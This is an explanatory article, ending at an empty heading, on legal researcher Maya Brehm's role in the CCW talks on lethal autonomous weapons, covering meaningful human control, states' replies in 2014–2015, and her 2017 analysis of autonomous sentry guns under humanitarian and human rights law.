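# Maya Brehm's contributions to the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

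## What were the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what part did Maya Brehm play in them?

Governments have held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than twelve years without agreeing on any binding rule about them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Maya Brehm, a legal researcher who works on the law of weapons, joined the talks in 2014 for Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO), and took part in 2015 as an invited expert. She later wrote a study of the relevant international law (2017) and a paper on attacks against people (2019).

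An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The CCW calls these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. According to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the core difficulty is that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know which specific target it will hit, or exactly when and where. A few weapons already work like this. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and attacks without anyone approving the particular target. Most delegations in 2014 nonetheless spoke of LAWS as future weapons.

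Two bodies of law are relevant to such weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals from the state, in peacetime and, alongside IHL, in war. The CCW deals with IHL. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), it had "rarely if ever considered" ethics and human rights before these talks. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a ban. Her reports on the first two meetings reflect a campaigner's perspective but are almost as detailed as minutes.

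### A treaty that runs on consensus

The CCW has 128 member states and five protocols, each on a type of weapon. Campaigners often cite the fourth, which pre-emptively banned blinding lasers in 1995.

Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol, an agenda or the rules for a single meeting. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted the participation of observers, and the annual meeting went ahead in informal mode. A single state cannot stop negotiations from starting, however, if a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, requires a conference to negotiate a new protocol. A former member of the US delegation, writing in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, thinks that such a majority probably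 exists already.

Consensus also affects how strongly a Geneva document can be taken as evidence of governments' positions. When the members first took up the subject in November 2013, they told the chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, to report on the discussions "under his own responsibility". If such a report records that "many" speakers favoured an idea, that is one diplomat's summary, and no government had to accept it. The later expert group's annual reports are stronger evidence because every participating state had to agree to the wording.

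People who represent no government can take part, but their standing varies a lot. Invited experts have the best position. They spoke in the official plenary and opened each thematic session. Simon-Michel wanted their presentations to "kick-off" the deliberations, and the diplomats then replied or asked questions. An organisation's delegate also speaks in the plenary, but as an observer and on the organisation's behalf. At the opening of the 2014 meeting, the NGOs spoke after lunch, once the states had finished, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014).

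A side event takes place outside the official session, usually over lunch, and the speaker addresses whichever delegates choose to come. Someone who writes a paper for delegates may never address anyone. One such paper, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), was background to a presentation by Richard Moyes at that year's meeting. Some outside papers enter the official series. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 2026 working papers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a body called the Human Flag Association alongside papers from Egypt and Türkiye. People in these roles have no part in the decision itself, because only states can give or withhold consensus.

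### From informal meetings to the vote that never came

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. By 15 November that year, the CCW's members had agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised. It ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. A second meeting followed from 13 to 17 April 2015 and a third in 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the matter then went to the treaty's Fifth Review Conference.

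That conference met in December 2016. Decision 1 in the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) established a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which took over the talks in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to every member state, and non-members and NGOs can attend as observers.

In 2019 the GGE affirmed eleven non-binding guiding principles. They include that IHL applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The group left the amount and kind of control over the weapon that this requires for further clarification.

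The GGE then made slow progress for several years, partly because of how it worked. Each year it received a new mandate and met for two weeks. Delegates dropped anything that lacked consensus by the last evening and began again the next year. In November 2023 the members instead gave it three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW (2025) later recalled, so the elements could end up in a treaty or a code of conduct.

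The chair gathered them in an evolving draft, the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This wording was provisional, because the group treated no part of the text as having consensus until all of it did. States still disagreed, among other things, about whether the characterisation should include the word "lethal". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory committee.

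The Seventh Review Conference, in the week of 16 November 2026, had to decide what came next. It opened with a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News covered that day in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 changed over the week. A clear majority backed it in the first days. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".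 At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

The remaining mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, with the instrument's legal force undecided. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his detail comes from corridor talk. But his account of the result agrees with the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News. In that report, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but granted that one could see the glass as half empty.

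### Brehm's part

Brehm first appeared at the talks on 14 May 2014, the second day of the CCW's first informal meeting on autonomous weapons. At a lunchtime side event on technical matters, she presented Article 36's proposal that people must keep meaningful human control over each individual attack. Article 36 recorded this on its web page *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, which is mistakenly headed "May 2015" although it covers the meeting of 13–16 May 2014. The organisation's director, not Brehm, delivered its plenary statement on 15 May, which he published as *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* (Nash, 2014).

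In the same month she attended a meeting on human control convened by UNIDIR. In the paper it published afterwards, UNIDIR thanks fifteen participants by name, including Brehm and Moyes, but does not give their employers. It takes sole responsibility for the paper's views. Brehm's presence shows that UNIDIR wanted to hear from her on the subject, but nobody can trace a particular sentence of the paper to her.

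Neither Brehm nor any other woman was on the official programme in 2014. Article 36 counted 17 invited experts, all men, in 18 speaking slots. Wareham later counted 18 presenters, also all men. Women from the Campaign met during the week to discuss a response. One suggestion was that men should refuse to sit on all-male panels, and Article 36 began to compile a list of men in the field who had promised to do so. At the April 2015 meeting, ten of the 30 presenters were women, and only the opening panel, on technology, was all male. The timing suggests that the protest may have led to this change, but that is a guess.

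Brehm, one of the ten, spoke on the afternoon of Tuesday 14 April 2015 in the first session on "characteristics", alongside Neil Davison, Marcel Dickow and Nehal Bhuta. Ambassador Päivi Kairamo of Finland chaired the session. Brehm's topic was meaningful human control, and the session also covered features that could help states to understand autonomous weapons. Eleven states and one NGO spoke afterwards. Wareham noted that most delivered detailed statements, whereas in the earlier sessions most had simply asked the experts questions.

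It is less clear in what capacity Brehm spoke. Wareham names the four presenters without their affiliations. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) reproduces the three interventions the organisation made that week, and Brehm's presentation is not among them. Her talk is therefore best read as her own rather than as an Article 36 statement, although she had promoted the same concept for the organisation eleven months earlier.

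Her two main texts came later. The Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a research and teaching institute, published the 2017 study on the limits that international humanitarian law and human rights law already place on autonomous weapons. Article 36 published the 2019 paper, in which she argues against using such weapons on people.

Brehm was one of the five peer reviewers of *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report published in June 2020 by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The report grew out of a workshop in June 2019. The list of participants includes Moyes but not Brehm, so any influence she had came through comments on the draft. Boulanin and colleagues call the reviewers' feedback "comprehensive and constructive", which is customary praise, and take responsibility for the contents themselves. Another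 SIPRI report, published in 2021, acknowledges comments from Brehm and Davison.

At some point she went to work for the ICRC. Her Just Security contributor profile, *Maya Brehm*, lists her as a legal adviser in its Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit. According to a similar profile on the ICRC's law blog, also titled *Maya Brehm*, she currently works on landmines, cluster munitions and other conventional weapons, and her areas of expertise include autonomous weapons. Neither profile is dated or mentions when she started, so it is unclear whether she reviewed the 2020 report as an outsider or as a colleague of some of its authors. The list of reviewers does not settle the question, because it also includes Kathleen Lawand, who had presented the ICRC's position in Geneva in 2015.

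## What did she tell states about human control in 2014 and 2015, and how did they respond?

Both of Brehm's talks were about "meaningful human control". Article 36 says it coined the longer form, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". According to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, the phrase first became influential through a briefing paper for the May 2014 meeting. Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) found nearly as many interpretations of the phrase as there were writers on the subject.

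In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) explained to delegates that the phrase "meaningful human control" rests on two premises. First, most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Second, someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such a person, whom Crootof calls a "rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat.

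### The 2014 talk: begin with the attack, not the technology

The side event on 14 May 2014 was titled "Technical and Operational Concerns". According to the programme from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), Brehm spoke alongside Noel Sharkey, Heather Roff and Jürgen Altmann, all from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an NGO of academics and engineers.

She presented Article 36's proposal that states first decide how much human deliberation and control each attack needs. A weapon that did not allow that much control would then be unacceptable, however it worked. Delegates tended to ask first what an autonomous weapon was and then whether it could be lawful, and they got stuck on the definition. Canada thought that any definition of autonomy would be subjective, and France called it "premature" to write one. Article 36 also argued that the question of human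 control concerns every state, whereas only a few may ever have access to the advanced technology.

Brehm gave a fuller account seven weeks later, speaking on behalf of the Campaign. In *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, Brehm (2014) called for a clear international rule that force may begin "only by human decision, after careful human consideration", with meaningful human control over every individual attack. She also called for a ban, which was the policy of the coalition she represented, and described a method for working out how much control is enough.

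Brehm's method starts from weapons that already act without direct human intervention. She cited certain mines, missiles and sensor-fused munitions, which use sensors to find a target after release. She proposed asking when, where and within what limits people accept such weapons today. The answers would indicate boundaries of time, space, context and effects beyond which nobody meaningfully controls which target the weapon identifies, selects and attacks. She did not insist on one adjective and spoke of "meaningful/adequate/appropriate human control".

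Brehm's method gives states something to check an abstract standard against, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that people control the weapons they use now. Merel Ekelhof pointed out on the ICRC's law blog in 2018 that the concept of human control rests on this assumption, and that discussions of the concept usually look only at the operator and the weapon at the moment of use. The second is that states agree on which existing weapons are acceptable. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which can stay active for years, but a government that still uses them could apply the same method and arrive at much looser limits.

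Delegates quickly took up the language of human control. Article 36 thought Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland made strong statements about control over individual attacks. Wareham added France, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands and the UK, and described human control as the meeting's "primary point of common ground". Brehm had used the same sentence in July, so this was a shared Campaign line, not an independent observation. The chair's draft report was more reserved, recording that many speakers thought the notion could be useful and that others wanted further study. None of this can be credited to one lunchtime talk, because Article 36 had made the same proposal in the plenary the day before.

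### The 2015 presentation: control over which part of an attack?

By April 2015 Brehm's affiliation had changed to the Geneva Academy, according to *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), a speaker list from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. This supports reading her 14 April presentation as her own.

The best guide to its content is a footnote. Crootof cites the opening two pages of the presentation for the point that an attack has different aspects over which people may have control. Her own list has five:

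- why someone or something is a target;
- how the attacker uses force;
- who or what suffers harm, directly or indirectly;
- when the force or the harm occurs;
- where it occurs.

The list is Crootof's, and she cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had raised similar questions. But it resembles the language Brehm's former colleagues were using. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, said that people expect human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects. Human Rights Watch (2016) later quoted a similar formula from Article 36 that added "what or whom they are used against".

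Separating the aspects matters because a commander can have firm control over one and very little over another. In an invented example, a commander wants to stop a column of tanks from reaching a bridge. She releases a munition that circles overhead and dives on vehicles whose heat and shape match a stored pattern. She could let it search 4 square kilometres around the bridge for ten minutes, or 1,600 square kilometres of countryside for twelve hours.

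Her reason for attacking is the same at the moment of release, and it almost certainly still holds ten minutes later. After eleven hours, the column may have turned back or surrendered, but the munition will keep searching for it. How she uses force hardly changes, because the warhead is identical, but she can no longer tell whether it will explode on an open road or beside a house.

She makes a single decision to launch in each case, but it determines far less in the long case, especially about who or what suffers harm. Suppose that on average one civilian vehicle per 10 square kilometres happens to match the pattern. The small area would contain 0.4 of them on average, few enough for her to check beforehand. The large area would contain 160, and more would drive in during the day. In the short case, she also knows that any strike will come within minutes and close to the bridge. In the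 long case, it could come at night or during the school run, in a village she has never looked at.

Thomas Nash of Article 36 made a closely related argument the next day, in a session on IHL. He said that a user has less control over the effects of a weapon that finds its own targets when it operates for longer, covers a wider area, relies on broader proxy indicators, or is surrounded by more people and objects that match those indicators. Proxy indicators are the measurable features, such as heat or shape, that stand in for "enemy tank". In the example, the duration and the area grew, and the number of matching vehicles grew with them. Broader indicators would reduce control even in the small area, because a munition that dives on anything warm and the size of a car is harder to control than one that recognises a single model of tank.

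Nash drew the legal conclusion that one attack can include several applications of force but must have limits in time and space. Commanders must be able to gather enough information about the setting to judge the military value, the risk to civilians, and whether the attack is lawful and morally acceptable. Without such limits, a government could call twelve hours of separate strikes a single "attack" and claim that one human decision covered them all. Article 36 published Nash's conclusion with its other interventions, and Brehm developed the legal case for these limits in her 2017 study.

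### What the states in the room said

The phrase had plenty of support before Brehm spoke. By Wareham's count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate on 13 April expressed interest in it, although her footnote names 19. Morley, a journalist from outside the Campaign, reported widespread agreement that controlling autonomous weapons was important, but no consensus on how to do it, in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015).

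The replies in Brehm's session were much less friendly. Wareham's report summarizes them from campaigners' notes and posted statements. No state addresses Brehm by name in these summaries, so the replies are best read as responses to the concept of human control, which the whole meeting was discussing.

France acknowledged the "large number" of references to meaningful human control but again found the notion "too vague", as it had the day before. It thought "autonomy" was more specific and suggested looking at predictability. Belarus agreed that the concept needed clarifying. India, which had been sceptical in 2014, said "our doubts have deepened", because the idea could not stand alone and its meaning, purpose and implications were unclear. Pakistan was "equally confused".

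Switzerland regarded meaningful human control as "an ethical not legal issue". It thought that words such as meaningful, effective, adequate and appropriate had "no meaning by themselves" and that states should discuss them in relation to a clearly identified goal. This is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but less so of Brehm's approach, which tied control to the individual attack and to limits of time and space. The two sides were closer on the legal point than they sound, because Boillot had conceded in November 2014 that existing law requires human control only implicitly. Article 36 wanted a new treaty to make the requirement explicit.

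China objected to the counting. It acknowledged that many states supported the concept but warned against assuming that those who had not spoken also did. The figures support its objection, since the 18 were only a fifth of the 90 countries at the meeting. The same objection applies to a legal claim reported by Crootof. Some writers, seeing little opposition, had concluded that meaningful human control was already customary international law and so binding on every state. After the statements of 14 April, it is hard to say that there was little opposition.

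Poland was the most constructive. It asked whether the concept could be a "starting point" for national strategies, and the next day called it a useful framework for discussion, as long as it did not prejudge the outcome. The Netherlands noted that many weapons reviews already consider how predictable human control will be, and asked what would be gained by focusing on LAWS.

The UK believed that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". It listed ten questions that its targeting staff work through to validate a target, and described the process as "fundamentally based upon human judgment". It said that a few of its defensive systems could operate automatically, but that a person always set the parameters. This did not resolve the problem Brehm and Nash had raised. A person who sets parameters for ten minutes around a ship has a good idea of what will happen, but may have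 very little idea if the parameters apply for a day over a large area.

Australia asked about selecting targets, and Cuba asked who would bear legal responsibility. ICRAC, the only NGO to speak, asked how states could achieve a standard that was meant to be normative, not technical.

### "Control" or "judgment"

The United States gave its main reply the following morning, 15 April 2015. At both meetings it had referred to a Pentagon policy that requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it now explained why it preferred that word. It said "meaningful human control" could be ambiguous, or people could read it too narrowly and miss the full range of activities involved. It added that human judgment was necessary throughout development, acquisition and use, and that a commander would have to weigh many factors before using such a weapon.

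Israel similarly thought it "safe to assume" that people would exercise judgment at every stage, from research to the decision to employ the weapon, and that the weapon would then operate as they had designed and programmed it.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" could affect which attacks were acceptable. If judgment during design and testing can make up for a lack of control later, the twelve-hour release in the example could be acceptable, because engineers had tested the munition carefully and a commander had thought about using it. But if every attack needs its own human control, good engineering cannot replace it. States that disagree about what control requires could still all vote for "meaningful human control". In the range of positions Crootof describes, one state might require a person to approve each action, another might want a person who can watch and veto, and a third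 might think that the original programming is control enough.

Several organisations tried to define the phrase. On the day of Brehm's 2014 talk, ICRAC told delegates that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate on the target, and a way to stop the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a well-tested weapon operated by trained people. Article 36's own 2016 list included predictable technology, accurate information, timely human action and accountability.

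Ekelhof compared definitions of this kind and saw so many parallels that she thought the disputes were mostly over details. But those details can change whether a weapon passes. A munition that nobody can recall for twelve hours fails ICRAC's test because there is no way to stop it, but it might pass the CNAS test if the commander knew enough when she released it.

The UNIDIR paper that followed the 2014 meeting Brehm attended had already raised the more basic question of whether people must control the weapon system as a whole, only its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), or each individual attack. Crootof takes up the same question. Brehm and Article 36 had chosen control over each individual attack, while the American position covered the whole life of the weapon.

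### Is vagueness a reason to drop the idea?

Article 36 answered the charge of vagueness before Brehm's session. On 13 April, Laura Boillot told the plenary that no delegation had argued for weapons without human control, or with control "devoid of meaning", and that states wanting a definition first should therefore push for focused work on one. She repeated this on 17 April and suggested that states examine how they ensure control over their existing weapons, as Brehm had proposed in July 2014.

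The call for more discussion was a sensible procedural reply. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) reported that many countries supported the concept, others wanted to explore it, and still others found it vague and unhelpful. All but the last group could easily accept more discussion.

But Article 36 also expected the discussion to lead to a ban. Boillot predicted that if states explained how they ensured meaningful human control, they would conclude that fully autonomous weapons had to be prohibited. The organisation told the 15 April session that it did not regard the concept as a framework for developing such weapons. Wareham was blunter and wrote that the term "simply mirrors" the Campaign's call for a ban. India had said that the purpose of the term was unclear. A government reading these statements could reasonably suspect that accepting the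 phrase meant accepting the ban, which is probably why Poland asked for a discussion that prejudged nothing.

In the same intervention, Article 36 also suggested that whether a state found the concept useful "probably depends" on whether it wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons. The replies do not support this. Pakistan was confused by the concept even though it supported a pre-emptive ban, and France found the phrase too vague even though it said it had no plans for weapons that fire autonomously.

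Crootof's defence is better because it does not assume the critics are insincere. She accepts that the standard is vague and thinks this may be its strength. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle and argue about its content later. For instance, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible term can also rule out extreme cases now and adapt as the technology changes. The law of weapons already relies on imprecise rules, such as the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury.

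The "floor" in Crootof's title is that no interpretation of meaningful human control should conflict with the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, or take priority over them. She argues that requiring human approval of every action could do harm in some settings, such as cyber defence, where a system may have to react faster than any person can. The floor also addresses a concern recorded in the 2015 chair's report, that using the phrase as a legal criterion could undermine targeting law by making it ambiguous.

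This seems the most convincing answer to France and India, but it does not settle how long and how wide a single attack may be, which Brehm's approach was designed to do. Existing law requires precautions in an attack, but if states disagree about those limits, the commander in the example cannot use a minimum standard based on existing law to determine whether twelve hours over 1,600 square kilometres is too much.

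A decade later, the GGE chair's 2025–2026 rolling text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It drops "meaningful" and pairs "control" with "judgment", the word the United States wanted instead. This looks like a compromise between the two camps of 2015. The United States has the clearest reason to contest "control", on the grounds it gave then. Switzerland's remark that such adjectives have no meaning by themselves also applies to "context-appropriate".

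## What limits did her 2017 study find in humanitarian and human rights law?

Brehm (2017) argued in *Defending the Boundary* that international humanitarian law (IHL) would never be the only law that applied to an autonomous weapon, and that in many cases it would not be the main one. When lawyers at the Geneva talks asked whether such a weapon could be lawful, they usually meant lawful under IHL. The study came out in May, six months before the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met.

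Her test case is an autonomous armed sentry that guards a border or the perimeter of a site. She chose it partly because supporters of autonomous weapons treat it as easy to justify. It sounds limited and defensive compared with a machine that roams a country looking for people to kill, which few people defend.

One such gun, the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDaam, already stood in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. DoDaam advertised that it could detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, and carry a heavy machine gun or a grenade launcher. The original version could fire by itself. By 2017 an operator had to unlock the trigger, because customers had been uneasy, but the company's engineers regarded this as "a temporary state". The same model reportedly guarded three airbases in the United Arab Emirates, the royal palace in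 Abu Dhabi, and various power plants and pipelines, so nobody can tell from the gun alone whether the law of war or the law of policing governs it.

### Which law governs the gun?

Human rights law applies by default, and international humanitarian law (IHL) modifies it for hostilities, the fighting between parties to an armed conflict. A shot counts as part of hostilities only if someone intends it to help one party by harming another. Lawyers call this link the "belligerent nexus".

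In Brehm's view, a machine has no intentions and makes no legal judgements, so the link has to come from the people who use it. Lawyers can presume the link for the shots that follow if a commander switches on the sentry to fight an enemy, but not if a guard switches it on to keep intruders out of a power plant, even if the country is at war.

Human control therefore affects the choice of law in two opposite ways. People need enough control over the weapon to use it as a means of warfare. But the more control they have over the area and the people in it, the weaker their case for applying the permissive rules of combat, because they could make an arrest instead.

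### Peacetime: a man walks towards the fence

Under human rights law, officials guarding a border in peacetime may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They must decide whether to use it on someone approaching the border based on what that person is doing at that moment. Brehm calls this the duty to individuate force. A sentry programmed to shoot anyone who crosses a line cannot satisfy this duty, because its owners decided to shoot before the person arrived.

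Brehm relies on European Court of Human Rights judgments about shootings along the UN buffer zone in Cyprus. They indicate that the authorities must still assess the individual case when someone ignores a warning, seems to have a weapon or wears an enemy uniform. A sentry weapon might be built to recognise such features, and DoDaam's engineers hoped to make theirs recognise uniforms.

Replacing guards with a machine also removes the usual justification for firing. A guard at the fence may have to shoot to save his own life, but if no guard is there, the person approaching may not be threatening anyone.

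Warning signs are not enough to satisfy human rights law. East Germany fenced and marked the mines and "automatic-fire systems" (actually fragmentation mines set off by tripwires) on its border, but the European Court found in 2001 that the border regime flagrantly infringed human rights. The precedent is less direct than it looks, because the regime also stopped almost the whole population from leaving, and the court considered the devices and the guards' orders together.

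A 2006 Turkish case is closer to the sentry. A boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces, but held that fences, signs and warnings to the villagers were "clearly insufficient". Brehm infers that human rights law does not completely ban automated killing zones, but that it requires a state to effectively keep out everyone the weapon might hit whom the state may not kill.

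Brehm requires the same personal control over each use of force, however good the sentry's sensors are and whatever it fires. Even if the sentry could reliably tell a violent criminal from a shepherd, the criminal also has a right to life, and someone would have to decide whether shooting him was necessary at that moment. Using pepper spray would not remove the need for this control, because "non-lethal" weapons sometimes kill, and holding a person at a fence can amount to detention, which brings further duties.

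This is the strongest part of the study. The case law it cites is mostly European and does not bind South Korea, Israel or the United States, but the rule that lethal force is a last resort also appears in the UN's 1990 principles on police firearms.

The law is less certain if the man is still on the foreign side of the fence. Human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", and the European Court has been inconsistent about whether shooting or bombing someone abroad is enough to bring them within it. In 2001 it held that people under NATO bombardment were outside the attackers' jurisdiction. In 2007 it held that people killed by fire from Turkish helicopters near the Iranian border were within Turkey's jurisdiction, whatever their exact location.

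Brehm argues that a state which constantly watches an area and can fire on anyone in it has enough control over those people to owe them obligations under human rights treaties, though she acknowledges that this is unsettled. Customary law protects the right to life in nearly the same terms, but if no treaty applies, the family of someone killed may have no international court to turn to.

### Could the sentry start a war?

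If the man is a soldier of the neighbouring state and the sentry kills him, Brehm claims that the killing cannot trigger an international armed conflict "on its own". She draws on a thesis in which the legal scholar Djemila Carron argues that such a conflict begins only when force can be traced directly to one state's intention to fight another. Accidents and acts by soldiers who exceed their orders do not count. If no human chose this target, the connection between the death and any such intention is too remote. Human rights law, which is stricter, therefore still governs the shooting.

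The claim is defensible but narrower than the phrase suggests. Brehm notes that lawyers still dispute the role of intention. Under another common interpretation, the law of international armed conflict applies as soon as there are people the Geneva Conventions protect, such as captured soldiers, so a border incident could trigger it without a decision to go to war.

Her claim also excludes sentries that a state deploys to fight. But a government could set its "border control" gun to fire on anyone in the neighbour's uniform. It would then be hard to argue that the government lacked hostile intent just because it had expressed that intent through the gun's settings. Brehm raises the question of target settings in a footnote but does not pursue it.

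The neighbouring state knows only that its soldier has been killed, and Carron thinks it may justifiably presume that the attack was intentional. If its commanders order their troops to return fire, that human decision starts the war a few minutes after the first shot. Brehm warns of "a real risk of escalation". Her argument is about how lawyers should classify the first shot, and it gives little reason to think that an autonomous sentry is safe on a tense border.

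### Active hostilities

If the two states are instead at war and the sentry protects a military base near the fighting, IHL permits categorical targeting. Soldiers may shoot the man if he belongs to the enemy's forces, even when he threatens nobody at that moment. They may not shoot him if he is wounded, surrendering, or a civilian taking no part in the fighting. Brehm accepts that this leaves some room for autonomous weapons.

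How much autonomy the law allows depends on what counts as one "attack", because many lawyers think the main targeting rules apply only to attacks. The drafters of Additional Protocol I reportedly considered that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. If the sentry gun directly endangers someone each time it selects a target, each selection is a new attack that needs its own human judgement, which leaves almost no autonomy. If switching on the gun instead counts as a single attack on everyone who might later match its settings, a commander could make one judgement and leave it running for months.

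Brehm takes a position between the two, much as Nash had in 2015. In her view, one attack may cover several shots if people limit its area and duration. Within those limits, she thinks they can arguably presume that an object with the shape and heat of an enemy tank is a lawful target. The presumption weakens as the area, duration or target description expands, especially if the description includes anything shaped like a human body. The man at the perimeter could be a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. Brehm developed this concern into a separate argument in *Targeting people* (2019).

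Brehm argues that limits on area and time are not enough. International humanitarian law requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. She concludes from these duties that humans must have "active and constant" control over every attack, meaning continuous control or at least frequent, periodic checks.

Other lawyers disagree. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom Brehm cites, envisage algorithms that measure doubt and adjust how much civilian harm the weapon may risk, so that people could make the main judgements in advance. Brehm concedes that IHL does not specify a procedure for applying its main targeting rules and that it tolerates some mistaken killings. Constant control is thus her interpretation of the law, and she qualifies it with "arguably" in her conclusion. She omitted that word when she summarised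 the point for a Geneva Academy web page announcing the study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017).

### A lull in the fighting

A week later the front has moved away. The soldiers at the base now control the surrounding land and could easily send a patrol to arrest the man. According to Brehm, once a state can use graduated force in this way, the sentry may no longer operate under the rules of hostilities. The sentry cannot make that legal judgement, so people must be able to notice the change and adjust the sentry's operation in time.

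If the man is an enemy soldier, this is the most contested step in her argument. She relies partly on the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, in which one factor is how much control a party has over the circumstances and the area. But she reports that many experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting thought the main test was the person's status, function or conduct. On that view, soldiers could still lawfully shoot an enemy soldier during the lull. Many specialists still recommend warnings and gradual escalation in unclear situations, as a matter of practice.

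Her argument is stronger where the army is plainly doing police work. According to an authoritative commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, guards may not open fire "automatically" on a prisoner of war, even one who crosses an established "death line". A sentry weapon that shot every escaping prisoner would break this rule even during a war.

One proposed solution is to program the weapon to apply human rights law at all times, on the assumption that it is always stricter than IHL. Brehm doubts that anyone can encode a whole body of law, and points out that human rights law is not always stricter. IHL completely forbids direct attacks on certain people, whereas human rights law allows lethal force against anyone if absolutely necessary.

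### Does constant control leave any autonomy worth having?

Supporters of autonomous weapons want them to react faster, keep working when an enemy jams communications, and keep soldiers out of danger. Constant human control removes much of the resistance to jamming, because a person needs a link to the weapon to stop an attack. Soldiers can still stay out of danger, since an operator can sit far away.

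The loss of speed hardly matters for the sentry gun. A man walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes about 26 minutes to cover 2.2 kilometres, the distance at which the Super aEgis II could detect him at night. That gives an operator time to look at the screen, warn him and send a patrol. Requiring a person to authorise each shot would make the weapon a remotely operated gun, which is more or less how its owners were using it in 2017.

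Speed matters much more against missiles or a column of vehicles. But in hostilities Brehm requires control over each attack rather than each application of force, so a machine could still choose among targets within a short, confined attack. She says the reasoning behind constant control would not outlaw cruise missiles, as long as people limit where and how long they operate independently. Even in policing, she does not rule out a scenario from Christof Heyns in which a weapon recognises a hostage-taker's face and fires in the split second when he is exposed. The weapon would have to work within very narrow limits and under constant supervision.

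The main difficulty is that she gives no interval for "frequent". An operator who checks every thirty seconds and one who checks every six hours could both claim to exercise periodic control. The munition that circles for twelve hours might pass or fail her test depending on how often someone checked it, and a government that wanted to use it could choose an interval that let it pass. Her standard clearly excludes a weapon that nobody supervises for a long time, but states would have to negotiate how often operators must check.

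### Explaining a shot afterwards

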